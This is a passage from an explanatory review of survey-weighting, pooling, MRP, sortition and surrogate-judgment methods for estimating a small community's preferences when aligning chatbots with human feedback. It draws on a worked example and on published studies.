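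Raking avoids this by measuring again after each step. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on gender, adjusts those weights to match on age, then on education, and repeats the cycle until the weights barely change. Raking needs only the overall population share for each characteristic, whereas post-stratification on several characteristics needs the share for every combination, such as women over 60 with a degree. Census tables don't always include those shares, and samples often have very few people in the smaller combinations.

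Raking can leave the share of people with a particular combination of traits badly wrong. Suppose half the users are women, half are religious, and religious women make up 35% of the total. A sample with 25 raters in each of the four cells has the right shares of women and of religious people, so raking leaves every weight at 1 and religious women at 25%. Post-stratification would give them a weight of 1.4. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against raking weights when the aim is to learn about a subgroup, provided figures for the combinations exist.

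### When people stay away because of what they think

Sarig and colleagues name two assumptions behind all these weights. One, called positivity, is that everyone in the target population had some chance of being in the sample. In their example, a survey meant to cover North America violates this assumption because it reaches only people in the United States. Weights are unlikely to make those respondents represent Canada, however much the analyst knows about them. C's missing raters are the same problem on a smaller scale.

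The other assumption, "missing at random", is easier to overlook. It requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to take part is unrelated to the answer. Suppose members of C who prefer X are four times as likely to sign up for online rating work as members who prefer Y, perhaps because people who make decisions with their families are also warier of telling a technology company about those decisions. Only 20% of C prefers X, but half of C's recruits will. After applying the correct weight of 2.5, the designer gets a total of 71.0%, which looks fine, and an estimate for C of 50%, which is 30 points too high. Hiring 20,000 people from C in the same way would give the same 50% with a tiny margin of error.

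The American magazine *Literary Digest* made this mistake in 1936. It sent its presidential poll to 10 million people, got about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won easily. The mailing lists left out many poorer voters. But Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to who replied, since people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return the form. Weighting by income might have corrected for the poorer voters missing from the mailing lists, but it couldn't have corrected for Roosevelt's supporters being less likely to reply than Landon's supporters with the same income.

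Demographic questions can't detect this kind of gap, because the people who stayed away would answer them the same way as the people who took part. The designer has to get answers from some of the people who stayed away, for instance by offering a random selection of them better pay or a more trusted interviewer, and compare those answers with the volunteers'.

### Copying the raters who are too few

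Eckman and colleagues used a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) to test how weighting affects a trained model. PAIR copies the answers of under-represented raters until the proportions match the population's, without changing the training software.

The researchers started from 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and simulated a population split equally between people quick to see offence and people slow to see it. The two types differed from the real annotators' average by between 5 and 30 percentage points, in opposite directions. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. The researchers deleted three of the quick type's labels, leaving six slow and three quick, so the weights were 0.75 for the slow type and 1.5 for the quick type. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gave 1 and 2, so PAIR copied each remaining quick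 label once.

They trained a small text classifier on each version and checked its calibration, or how closely its predicted probability for a tweet matched the share of annotators who had called it offensive. With unbalanced labels, calibration got worse as the two types moved further apart. With the copied labels, it stayed close to that of the classifier trained on representative data. The F1 score, which measures accuracy on yes-or-no answers, hardly differed between versions, because a tweet that 74% of people find offensive and one that 69% find offensive both count as a "yes". Calibration matters more for preference training, because a reward model learns the size of the majority as well as which side has it.

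The results were weaker for hate speech, where PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1 across all the tweets. It seemed to help on the 360 tweets where between 40% and 60% of annotators saw hate speech. Eckman and colleagues attribute the overall failure to the way they built the simulation and to the rarity of the label, which annotators had applied in only 16.7% of cases. A designer who needs a small group's judgment on something rare is likely to have the same difficulty.

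The simulation's conditions also favored the method, because there were only two types of people, the researchers knew everyone's type, and nothing else affected the labels. Eckman and colleagues stress that in practice, weighting reduces bias only when the recorded characteristics are related to the answers. Rounding can also make the copying fail. In the running example, B's weight is 1.43 times A's. If the designer scales A's weight to 1, B's also rounds to 1 and PAIR copies nobody. Including seven copies of each answer from A and ten of each from B would fix that, as would putting the weights directly into the training formula.

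### Choosing raters by lottery

Sortition means selecting people by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied it to 1,394 of PRISM's raters, targeting the US adult population. The researchers set quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category had to come within a tenth of its share of the population, and the largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. Many different panels could meet the quotas, so the algorithm gives each a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities to maximise the lowest chance of selection any rater has, then the second lowest, and so on.

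The Hard Panel scheme uses the lottery to draw one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, 5,737 of the 57,750 available. The Soft Panel scheme keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of being selected in the lottery. Both also divide each rater's influence by the number of comparisons that person made, so prolific raters don't count for more.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write 3,000 test questions from the 75 principles that Americans had produced for Collective Constitutional AI, and then to rank the trained models' answers by how well they fit the principles. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, Hard Panel training beat training on all the raters 61.8% of the time and training on PRISM's own representative American sample 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel training beat training on all the raters 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for two smaller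 models.

The Soft Panel result measures the effect of reweighting, and it is barely better than chance. Even that small gain may not come from demographics, because the Soft Panel also gave equal weight to prolific and occasional raters, which the ordinary training run did not. The Hard Panel's lead is harder to explain, because the researchers prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. On average, then, the two schemes pull the model towards the same preferences. But the researchers drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. The Hard Panel model was also trained on each comparison about ten times as often, since every model got the same number of training steps. Retraining it with fewer steps narrowed its lead but did not change the order. The researchers suggest that the lottery covers scarce groups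 better than a fixed sample does, which several draws would help to test.

A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), adds a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". In its results, the Soft Panel does relatively better when drawing a panel would discard a lot of good data.

The quotas described Americans, but the people who filled them didn't have to live in the United States, which matters a great deal to small groups. Of the 145 panel members, 56 came from PRISM's American study, 27 from its British one, and 62 from elsewhere. A married Catholic graduate in another country could take the place of a married Catholic graduate in Ohio. The researchers disclose this and describe it as a compromise to enlarge the pool. Substituting people this way assumes that the seven attributes predict preferences about chatbots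 equally well everywhere, and Kirk and colleagues found signs that they may not. In the PRISM data, one of Google's models ranked four places lower among American participants than overall.

One result supports the compromise, since the mostly foreign panel beat the all-American sample on principles that Americans had written. Perhaps balance on the seven attributes matters more than country, or perhaps the principles are broad enough for people in many countries to accept. We can't tell which from this test, because the panel's model also had the benefit of equalised raters. The danger is clearer for C. If the designer fills C's places with people abroad who have the same attributes, the records will show C as present when the answers are an estimate from a related group. That may be a reasonable estimate, but the designer should label it as one and check it.

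The other choice was to set no quota for "Other" and "Prefer not to say", because sparse or ambiguous answers could have made the quotas impossible to meet. The panel could therefore contain any number of such people, including none. Members of small communities are especially likely to end up in these categories, either because the form has no box for them or because they have reason not to tick it. With its own category, C would have a quota of seven of the 145 seats, but if C is counted under "Other", a panel with no members of C would pass every check. People who decline to answer may also hold different views from people who say they belong to C, which brings back the problem of missing at random. At a minimum, designers should publish how many panel members fall into each category that has no quota, and ask those who chose "Other" to describe themselves.

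Even with a quota for every category, the method controls each attribute separately, as raking does. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but no Muslim women.

### Proportional results without group labels

None of these methods works when some raters belong to C but nobody recorded which ones. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do without labels by using the comparisons themselves to work out how many people hold each opinion.

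For each reply, the method finds the rival that beats it most often. Suppose Reply Z loses to its strongest rival 70% of the time. Then at most 30% of raters can have Z as their favourite, since anyone who liked Z best would have chosen it. The method calculates this ceiling for every reply and has the model produce replies in proportion to the ceilings. If X and Y are the only replies and 74% of raters prefer X, the ceilings are 74% and 26%, so the model gives X 74% of the time. After ordinary training, the model gave X 98.5% of the time.

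With three or more replies, head-to-head comparisons can't always reveal the exact share of people who favour each one. Suppose half of one population ranks the replies X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, while half of a second population ranks them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every comparison is a tie in both populations, yet Y is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the true shares, so their method gives upper limits instead.

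They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. At its most proportional setting, the new method recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of fans would warrant, and its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 59.9% of the time. There was nearly no difference on a small language model, where the new method was slightly more proportional than DPO in two of three tests and less proportional in the third.

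A designer could use this method to keep minority opinions from disappearing in training, even where asking about membership is illegal or dangerous. But it recovers only the raters' shares, so if C is absent, Reply Y gets 26% instead of the 30.5% it would get from the full population. The method also doesn't direct Reply Y to the people who want it, so a member of C who asks for advice would still get Reply X about three times in four.

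## Estimating a group's preferences from related groups

A designer who recruits 20 people from C gets an estimate with a margin of error of about 18 points. Partial pooling can make that estimate more stable by combining it with a prediction based on other groups, and it produces an estimate for C even if nobody from C has answered. Its accuracy depends on how closely C resembles those groups.

### How partial pooling works

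The simplest version is a weighted average:

estimate = (n × own mean + k × pooled prediction) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of raters from C, and the own mean is the share of them who prefer X. The pooled prediction comes from other groups and is given the weight of k raters. Suppose k is 20 and the designer uses B's figure of 50% as the pooled prediction.

| Raters from C | Share of them preferring X | Estimate for C |
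|---|---|---|
| 0 | No data | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 25% |

With no raters from C, the formula returns B's figure. With 20, it weights C's answers and B's figure equally, and with 100, it gives C's answers five times the weight of B's figure.

Choosing k means assuming a certain amount of difference between groups. In the usual statistical model behind this formula, the beta-binomial, a k of 20 and a prediction of 50% imply that a group like C typically differs from the prediction by about 11 points. If such groups typically differed by 30 points, k would be just under 2, and the estimate for C from the same 20 raters would be about 22%. Analysts normally estimate k by measuring how much the groups they can observe differ. This requires data on many groups, so a designer with data on only A and B has almost no basis for estimating k.

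Pooling reduces random error but can add bias. The 20 raters' own mean has a standard error of about nine points. Averaging it equally with B's figure halves that to about 4.5 points but pulls the estimate 15 points towards B. The designer would do better to ignore B here. Pooling would have helped if B's figure had been within about 15 points of C's true 20%.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

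MRP replaces the single borrowed figure with a prediction based on several characteristics. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in small places from national surveys. The method first uses a regression to predict opinion for each type of person, then averages those predictions, weighting each by how common that type is in the place (Marbach, 2026, *Bounding MrP*).

For the chatbot, the regression could start from a baseline tendency to prefer X, then add adjustments for a rater's age, religious practice and group. It is multilevel because it treats the group adjustments as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Partial pooling again keeps the adjustment for a group with few raters close to zero unless their answers are very unusual. A group with no raters gets an adjustment of exactly zero, the middle of the curve.

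Suppose the designer fits this regression to raters from A and B, then looks up C's make-up in a census.

| Type of person | Predicted support for X | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, not practising | 85% | 5% |
| 40 or over, not practising | 75% | 5% |
| Under 40, practising | 50% | 40% |
| 40 or over, practising | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying each prediction by its share and adding the results gives 43%. This is better than B's flat 50% because it adjusts for C being older and more devout than the raters, but it is still 23 points too high. MRP assumes that the pattern in the groups with data also holds in the group without it, so that a practising 50-year-old in C would answer like one in A or B. If C's members also live with their parents for longer, or depend on relatives for work, the regression can't account for that.

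Like post-stratification, the second step needs the population share of every combination of traits, but statistical agencies often withhold such detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy. They may also never have asked about the traits that matter most. Marbach's example is party identification, a strong predictor of opinion that censuses rarely record.

Analysts often fill in the missing table by assuming that the characteristics are unrelated, or by borrowing the relationship from a national survey. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest MRP estimates that the available tables allow. If the designer knew only that 90% of C practises and 45% is under 40, the estimate could be from 42.5% to 43.5%. The range is narrow because age has a fairly similar effect among people who don't practise (10 points) and those who do (20 points). If the effects were equal, there would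 be only one possible estimate.

Marbach tried the method on four Swiss referendums, combining a census table of age, gender and education with separate party vote shares. In three of the four, even the least accurate estimates within the bounds were closer overall to the cantons' actual results than ordinary MRP estimates based on the census table alone. The bounds became much wider when the regression let the effect of party vary with age, gender and education. The bounds also start from the regression's predictions for each type of person, so the designer could not tell from a range of 42.5% to 43.5% that C's true figure is 20%.

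### Ten methods on a Korean media survey

Researchers can test how well such estimates work for unsurveyed groups by hiding the answers of a group they have surveyed. Howard Kim did this with the Korea Media Panel Survey in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026). Kim divided the 8,675 people in the 2024 data into 14 segments by sex and seven age bands. The task was to estimate what share of each segment used each of six services, including YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions.

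Kim drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and gave the same samples to ten methods. In one version, every segment could appear in the sample. In another, Kim removed one segment at a time and used the methods to estimate it from the rest. A third version used answers from 2024 to estimate figures for 2025. Kim registered the design, the methods and seven predictions before running the comparison, but had already analysed the same survey and run a small pilot.

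Two of the ten methods used synthetic respondents, invented Koreans for whom a language model answered the survey. Kim tested answers from Google's Gemini and LG's EXAONE separately. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, with EXAONE's results for the two synthetic methods.

| Method | Segment in sample, 50 people | Segment in sample, 800 people | Segment hidden, 50 people | Segment hidden, 800 people |
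|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's survey, unchanged | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Previous year's survey, updated with the sample | 4.60 | 2.47 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 3.02 | 11.09 | 4.59 |
| Synthetic answers, corrected for bias | 8.66 | 6.76 | 9.52 | 7.88 |
| Regression on age and sex | 10.62 | 7.29 | 12.13 | 9.02 |
| Raking | 13.00 | 4.71 | 12.65 | 11.31 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 10.21 | 3.30 | 14.21 | 12.62 |
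| Segment's own average | 13.04 | 4.71 | 13.70 | 12.09 |
| Overall average for everyone | 13.00 | 11.30 | 13.70 | 12.09 |
| Synthetic answers, updated with the sample | 10.27 | 3.56 | 14.42 | 14.43 |

Among the methods that relied only on the new sample, MRP had the lowest average error at every sample size. When every segment could appear, MRP with 100 people was about as accurate as the segments' own averages with 384. The comparison tested only MRP's regression step, because each of Kim's segments was a single type of person and left nothing to average in the second step.

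The previous year's survey did even better on hidden segments, because it included people from those segments. It also had 9,699 respondents, and when Kim cut it to the size of the new samples, MRP did better every time. A designer who has an old but large survey of C on the same question should probably use it before borrowing from other groups.

Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. With small samples, MRP's worst error on a hidden segment was 49.5 points. A designer who needs a figure for C alone can't offset an error like that with good estimates for other groups.

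### Why some estimates never improve

Three of the methods have the same error on hidden segments with 800 people as with 50, apart from rounding. One simply repeats the previous year's figures and ignores the new sample. The other two start with a fixed figure for each segment, from the previous year's survey or from the synthetic answers, and update it with whatever answers the segment supplies. If y of a segment's n respondents use a service, and p₀ is the starting figure, the estimate is

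(y + p₀κ) / (n + κ).

This is the earlier pooling formula with κ in place of k. For a hidden segment, y and n are both zero, so κ cancels and the estimate is p₀. Answers from other segments can change κ without changing that estimate. Similarly, a designer who uses B's 50% as a fixed starting figure for C will still estimate 50% for C, however many more raters they hire from A.

MRP improved because it used the other segments to predict the hidden one. When Kim hid women in their twenties, men in their twenties were still in the sample, and having more of them gave a better estimate of how people in their twenties behave. Pooling towards the overall average did not link segments of the same age, so it hardly improved. Kim acknowledges that removing a whole age band would have been harder and did not try it. C's position is closer to that harder case, since no rater belongs to C.

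### When synthetic answers helped

Kim had predicted that the synthetic methods would beat both MRP and pooling towards the overall average on hidden segments. Of 40 comparisons, 10 favoured the synthetic methods, 22 favoured their rivals, and 8 were too close to call under a rule Kim had set in advance. All 10 of the synthetic methods' wins were against pooling. Before correction, the synthetic answers were off by about 14 points. Kim measured how this error varied with age in the segments that had real answers, then subtracted the expected error in every segment. The corrected answers beat MRP by 1.56 points on average with 50 people, but not consistently enough to count as a win, and MRP was clearly ahead with 400 or more.

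After seeing these results, Kim tried adding the synthetic answers to the MRP regression as another predictor. Gemini's answers reduced MRP's error on hidden segments by 2.75 points with 50 people and 0.93 with 800. EXAONE's answers reduced it by only 0.83 points with 50 people and made no reliable difference with 200 or more.

Synthetic answers can be useful predictors even when they are poor estimates. Suppose the synthetic respondents put use of a service at 90% among the young and 50% among the old, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. Both estimates are too high, but they correctly show that young people use the service more. The regression can use segments with known figures to estimate how real use varies with synthetic use, then predict the figure for a hidden segment. A designer could use synthetic answers for C the same way, provided enough other groups have both real and synthetic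 answers to fit the regression.

This result is weaker evidence than the registered ones because Kim designed the method after seeing how the others had performed. Part of the gain may also come from using a basic version of MRP. A stronger version, which treated neighbouring age bands as similar, cut the error at 50 people from 11.09 to 9.86 points without any synthetic answers. Adding Gemini's answers cut the error by a further 1.53 points, but adding EXAONE's did not reduce it.

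Kim could have foreseen another failure of the synthetic answers before starting. The survey's "teens" segments cover ages 10 to 19, but the invented people included nobody under 19, so every synthetic teenager was 19, compared with 15.5% of the real ones. The EXAONE answers differed from those of real 19-year-olds by 7.45 points on average, and from those of all real teenagers by 11.84. The first figure is rough because only 75 real 19-year-olds took the survey.

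Something similar could easily happen with C. If the only members of C in a dataset are young emigrants who speak English, an estimate labelled "C" will describe young emigrants.

### Intervals that were too narrow

Three of the methods, including MRP, also produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95 times in 100. Even with no segment hidden, MRP's intervals contained the true figure 85.8% of the time with 50 people and 81.9% with 800. When Kim used 2024 answers to estimate 2025 figures, the rate was 68.6% with 50 people and 52.3% with 800.

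More data made the problem worse because the intervals measure random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, while errors in the model's assumptions stay the same size. Coverage was lowest for services that almost everyone or almost nobody in a segment used. With samples of 100, MRP's intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time in the quarter of cases closest to 0% or 100%. The same would probably apply to a small group whose members nearly all agree. A designer who reports "43%, plus or minus five" for C should treat the five as a minimum.

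All of these figures concern media use. Age is a strong predictor of whether someone uses a messaging app, but it may be a much weaker predictor of whether they want a chatbot to send them to their parents for advice. Kim's ranking of the methods could well hold for preference data, though the errors may differ in size. Kim cites an earlier study of 89 political issues in which MRP's advantage depended on having strong predictors and a large enough sample.

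### Hiding groups from a model of offensiveness

Judgments of offensive language are closer to preference data. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three datasets in which many people had labelled the same texts. They asked language models to predict what share of a broad population would find a text offensive, then whether a person with a given background would be more or less likely to find it offensive, and finally that person's own answer.

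In one test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a dataset called D3CODE after hiding one group from each demographic category: people from Oceania, Brazilians, people over 50, people who gave their gender as "Other", and one of ten socioeconomic levels. On yes-or-no answers, the model did as well for the hidden groups as for the others, but only slightly better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy for individual answers was 55.6% for hidden groups and 54.6% for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

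The estimated percentages were less accurate for the hidden groups. When Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text across all the hidden groups' annotators, the mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.070 for groups the model had trained on. The typical errors were therefore about 35 and 26 percentage points. Some of the difference may be noise, because the hidden groups may have had fewer annotators per text, which would make their averages less reliable.

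The mean squared error for individual groups was 0.310 when they were hidden and 0.255 when they were not. Answering 50% every time would have done better, since its error can never exceed 0.25. The model gave a yes or no for each person, so its estimate for a group with only one or two annotators on a text could jump between 0% and 100%. A designer who needs to know whether C's support for X is 20% or 45% could not rely on this model.

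The test also used only one model and one dataset. Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for the five hidden groups, so we can't tell whether, for example, Brazilians were much easier to predict than people over 50. These groups weren't completely new to the model either. Although it was given no labels from Brazilians, its original training presumably included a good deal of text about Brazil, so the result reflects both that training and what the model learned from other annotators.

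Across the three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Sharing a demographic label with C is therefore weak evidence that a particular person will answer as C's members do. Groups can still differ substantially, though. In the running example, A and C are 60 points apart, but knowing whether each user belongs to A, B or C would explain only about 14% of the variation in votes, because most people in A agree with one another and C is too small to add much variation.

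### Starting from a few answers

Several newer methods try to estimate the target group's preferences from only a few of its answers. They train a model on many groups so that it learns to adapt to another one. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) repeatedly gave a small neural network some of a group's answers and trained it to predict the rest. Given a few answers from an unfamiliar group, the trained network could then predict its other answers without further training.

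The tests used opinion surveys covering 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. On average, the method matched the groups' answers 7.1% better than the best alternative for the American groups and 8.4% better for the countries. The survey questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how well the method would predict choices between chatbot replies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, but for individual users instead of groups.

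*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a group. Its algorithm takes one training step on comparisons in a language, checks how well the adjusted model predicts other comparisons in that language, and then changes the model's starting point to improve those predictions. After many rounds across languages, the model should need only a little data to adapt to a new language. With 100 comparisons in the target language, the method improved win rates over standard training by up to 33.4%. Lin and colleagues report that the advantage held for different mixes of training languages, including ones distant from the target. A higher win rate might reflect better grammar as well as a better grasp of what speakers value, so these results are only indirect evidence that speakers of one language can stand in for speakers of another.

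In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a small set of preference labels to produce a large one. They fed pairs of replies to a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on up to 500 pairs labelled by people to tell preferred replies from rejected ones by their activations. The probe labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, which they used for ordinary preference training.

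On a standard dataset, this method beat training directly on the same 500 labels for four of five models. With DPO, direct training caught up once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The probe was right only about 60% of the time on that dataset, but human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tried it on PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight set-ups, the resulting model did better than one trained directly on all of the group's labels at writing replies similar to those the participants had preferred. Both exceptions used DPO. Another language model scored the similarity, and nobody from the group judged the replies. PRISM's African participants all came from one country, so "Africa" is another label that covers more people than the data do.

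Galatolo and Beloucif found that in a model that had only learned to predict text, the activations for PRISM participants' preferred and rejected replies were clearly different, but much of that difference disappeared after standard preference training. They conclude that models aligned to mainstream preferences are poor judges for other groups. If they are right, a designer working on C's behalf should train the probe on a model from before its preference training.

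None of this helps when C has supplied no labels. Even 500 labels can come from very few people, since eight raters would be enough at Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per rater. If seven of the eight were young men from the capital, the probe would apply their preferences to 50,000 pairs, and the resulting dataset would look far better supported than it was because of its size.

### Choosing the donor group

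Every method for estimating the preferences of a group with no answers depends on a donor group, whose answers stand in for the missing ones. Suppose C is a religious minority that lives alongside A, speaks the same language as B, shares a religion with group D in another country, and shares a history of forced resettlement with group E. Any of these four groups would be a defensible donor.

| Donor | What it shares with C | Donor's support for X | How often a model trained on that figure gives X | Estimate for C with 20 of its own raters | Estimate for C with 100 of its own raters |
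|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Place | 80% | 99.6% | 50% | 30% |
| B | Language | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| E | Experience | 35% | 7.8% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| D | Religion | 25% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 20.8% |

The fourth column uses the same training settings as before. With no raters from C, the choice of donor determines whether C's members almost always get Reply X or almost never do. D is the best donor, but the designer can't tell that from the table because they don't know C's true figure.

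A good donor shares the causes behind people's answers, and those causes vary with the question. Religion may matter most for advice about marriage. E's experience of being moved by force may be a better guide for advice on whether to call the police, and C's neighbours in A may be the best donors for a question about which local clinic to visit. Language probably matters most for how formal or direct a reply should sound.

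Groups that agree overall can still disagree about particular texts. In the D3CODE data, Japanese annotators were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive, but Wang and colleagues describe a text on a historically sensitive subject that a Japanese annotator found offensive and most people did not. An estimate based on a donor group that usually agrees with Japanese annotators might still be wrong for that text.

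The studies here are little help in ranking the four kinds of resemblance. Lin and colleagues tested donors chosen by language, and the estimates for Kim's hidden segments drew mostly on people of the same age. Neither study tested religion or shared experience as a basis for choosing donors. Data are also easiest to find for the less suitable groups. D and E may be missing from preference datasets for the same reasons as C, which would leave the designer with A and B.

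A designer with data on many groups can include several kinds of resemblance in an MRP regression and estimate how much each one matters, rather than picking one donor. The Swiss model that Marbach reused did something like this by including each canton's shares of German speakers and Catholics. The approach of Zhao and colleagues offers another way to choose donors. If C has already answered some questions, even on unrelated subjects, the designer can look for groups that gave similar answers and check whether the resemblance holds across several topics.

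Members of C can also say which groups they think they resemble, and why. They may know that D follows a stricter branch of the religion, or that people in E resent being compared with them. Asking them takes far less time than collecting hundreds of preference comparisons, and it gives them some influence over whose preferences stand in for theirs.

The designer should choose the donor and write down the reasons before looking at the donor's answers. Otherwise a company that already prefers Reply X can pick A, cite the shared neighbourhood, and present its own preference as an estimate of C's. Calculating the estimate with every plausible donor also helps. The choice hardly matters if all of them favour Y, but if they disagree as much as these four do, the designer has learned mainly that the estimate depends on the donor.

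More raters from C reduce that dependence, but slowly if k stays at 20. The highest and lowest estimates are 55 points apart with no raters from C, 27.5 with 20, about nine with 100, and five with 200. With 200 raters, C's own answers have a standard error of less than three points, and the designer no longer needs a donor.

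## Asking other people to judge on the group's behalf

Until C has enough raters of its own, the designer can also ask other people what C would choose. B's raters had an easier task as donors, because they only said which reply they wanted for themselves. People judging for C have to predict someone else's preferences, so their answers depend on how well they know C and how well they can set aside their own preferences.

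### Who knows what

| Stand-in | Likely to know | What may bend their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, such as raters from A | C's public image, and perhaps a few neighbours | Stereotypes, their own preferences, and no cost to them if they are wrong |
| People who share C's label but not its circumstances, such as emigrants, city-dwellers or graduates | The language, the customs, and family life as they remember it | Out-of-date memories, a different income, and sometimes having left because they disagreed |
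| Relatives and carers | One or two members in great detail | Their own wishes, and a stake in the outcome |
| Professionals, such as doctors and teachers | Many members, but in one setting | The aims of their profession, and seeing mostly people with problems |
| Advocacy organisations | Common complaints, history and law | Campaign goals, donors, and a reason to play down disagreement within C |

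Relatives have an unusually direct stake in this example because Reply Y advises involving the family. The designer would be asking a mother whether the chatbot should send her son to her.

People who share one trait with a group, such as living in the same city, can also differ from it in ways that affect their judgment. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites research from the Global South in which men's sense of which streets were safe missed risks that women perceived. A man could know every street in the city and still be a poor judge of safety on women's behalf.

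In research on robots for autistic people, professional aims can override autistic people's own preferences. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found that most of these studies left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth left out their views altogether. Most of the papers focused on providing treatment. Earlier work had found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9% of the studies used such robots.

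Nobody seems to have measured how well emigrants or advocacy organisations predict the preferences of the communities they come from or speak for. The best measurements of how well people predict each other's preferences come from medicine.

### Relatives predicting patients' choices

When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates with hypothetical cases while the patient can still answer. One case describes someone who has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine, and is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether, in that condition, they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

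Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, draw on a review of 16 such studies, which collected 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin state law would appoint. Couples and families who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who hadn't. In several studies, physicians did worse than surrogates.

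Shalowitz and colleagues then built a crude rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. The rule uses no personal information about the patient, not even age or religion. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to apply the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful.

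The rule does well because it predicts the majority's preference for everyone. In one survey it draws on, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would always be wrong about anyone who disagreed, whereas a spouse might have known what that person wanted.

Later studies suggest that spouses often don't know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people over 50 in Switzerland thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners said. Between 35% and 81% were right, depending on the question, although more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. But people who said they knew their partner's medical wishes very well did get about half a question more right, out of three, than people who said they didn't.

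Even the 81% is lower than the score from simply assuming that every partner agreed with the majority. The figure comes from a question about life-prolonging treatment when recovery is unlikely, which 94.6% of the participants wanted to forgo, so that assumption would have been right about 95% of the time. Some of the gap comes from people who ticked "no idea".

Newer evidence also suggests that discussion can help. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that covered dementia and found that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71%. Five of the papers linked better predictions to earlier discussion or planning, although others found no benefit. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail about end-of-life care had 1.89 times the odds of predicting correctly. People who have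 such talks may already be closer. But in a smaller study, surrogates also did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher, which suggests that listening itself can help. A designer could apply this with little effort by having stand-ins hear members of C talk about family advice before making predictions.

Several of the dementia studies also found that carers consistently underestimated how much various things mattered to the patient, including not being a burden to others. A relative may find that wish particularly hard to see because they are the person the patient is trying to protect.

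### Predictors, and who controls them

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) replaces the crude rule with statistical models, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The simplest of its three models uses only demographic data, another uses information likely to be in health records, and the most personal adds individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy reaching 70.6%. But the gain over knowing the majority view is probably modest. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey programme, 63.3% wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63% of the time.

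Other researchers want to train a language model on data about a single patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea but have not yet completed or tested their own prototype. They acknowledge that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who can no longer answer. The best available test is to compare predictors on people who can still answer.

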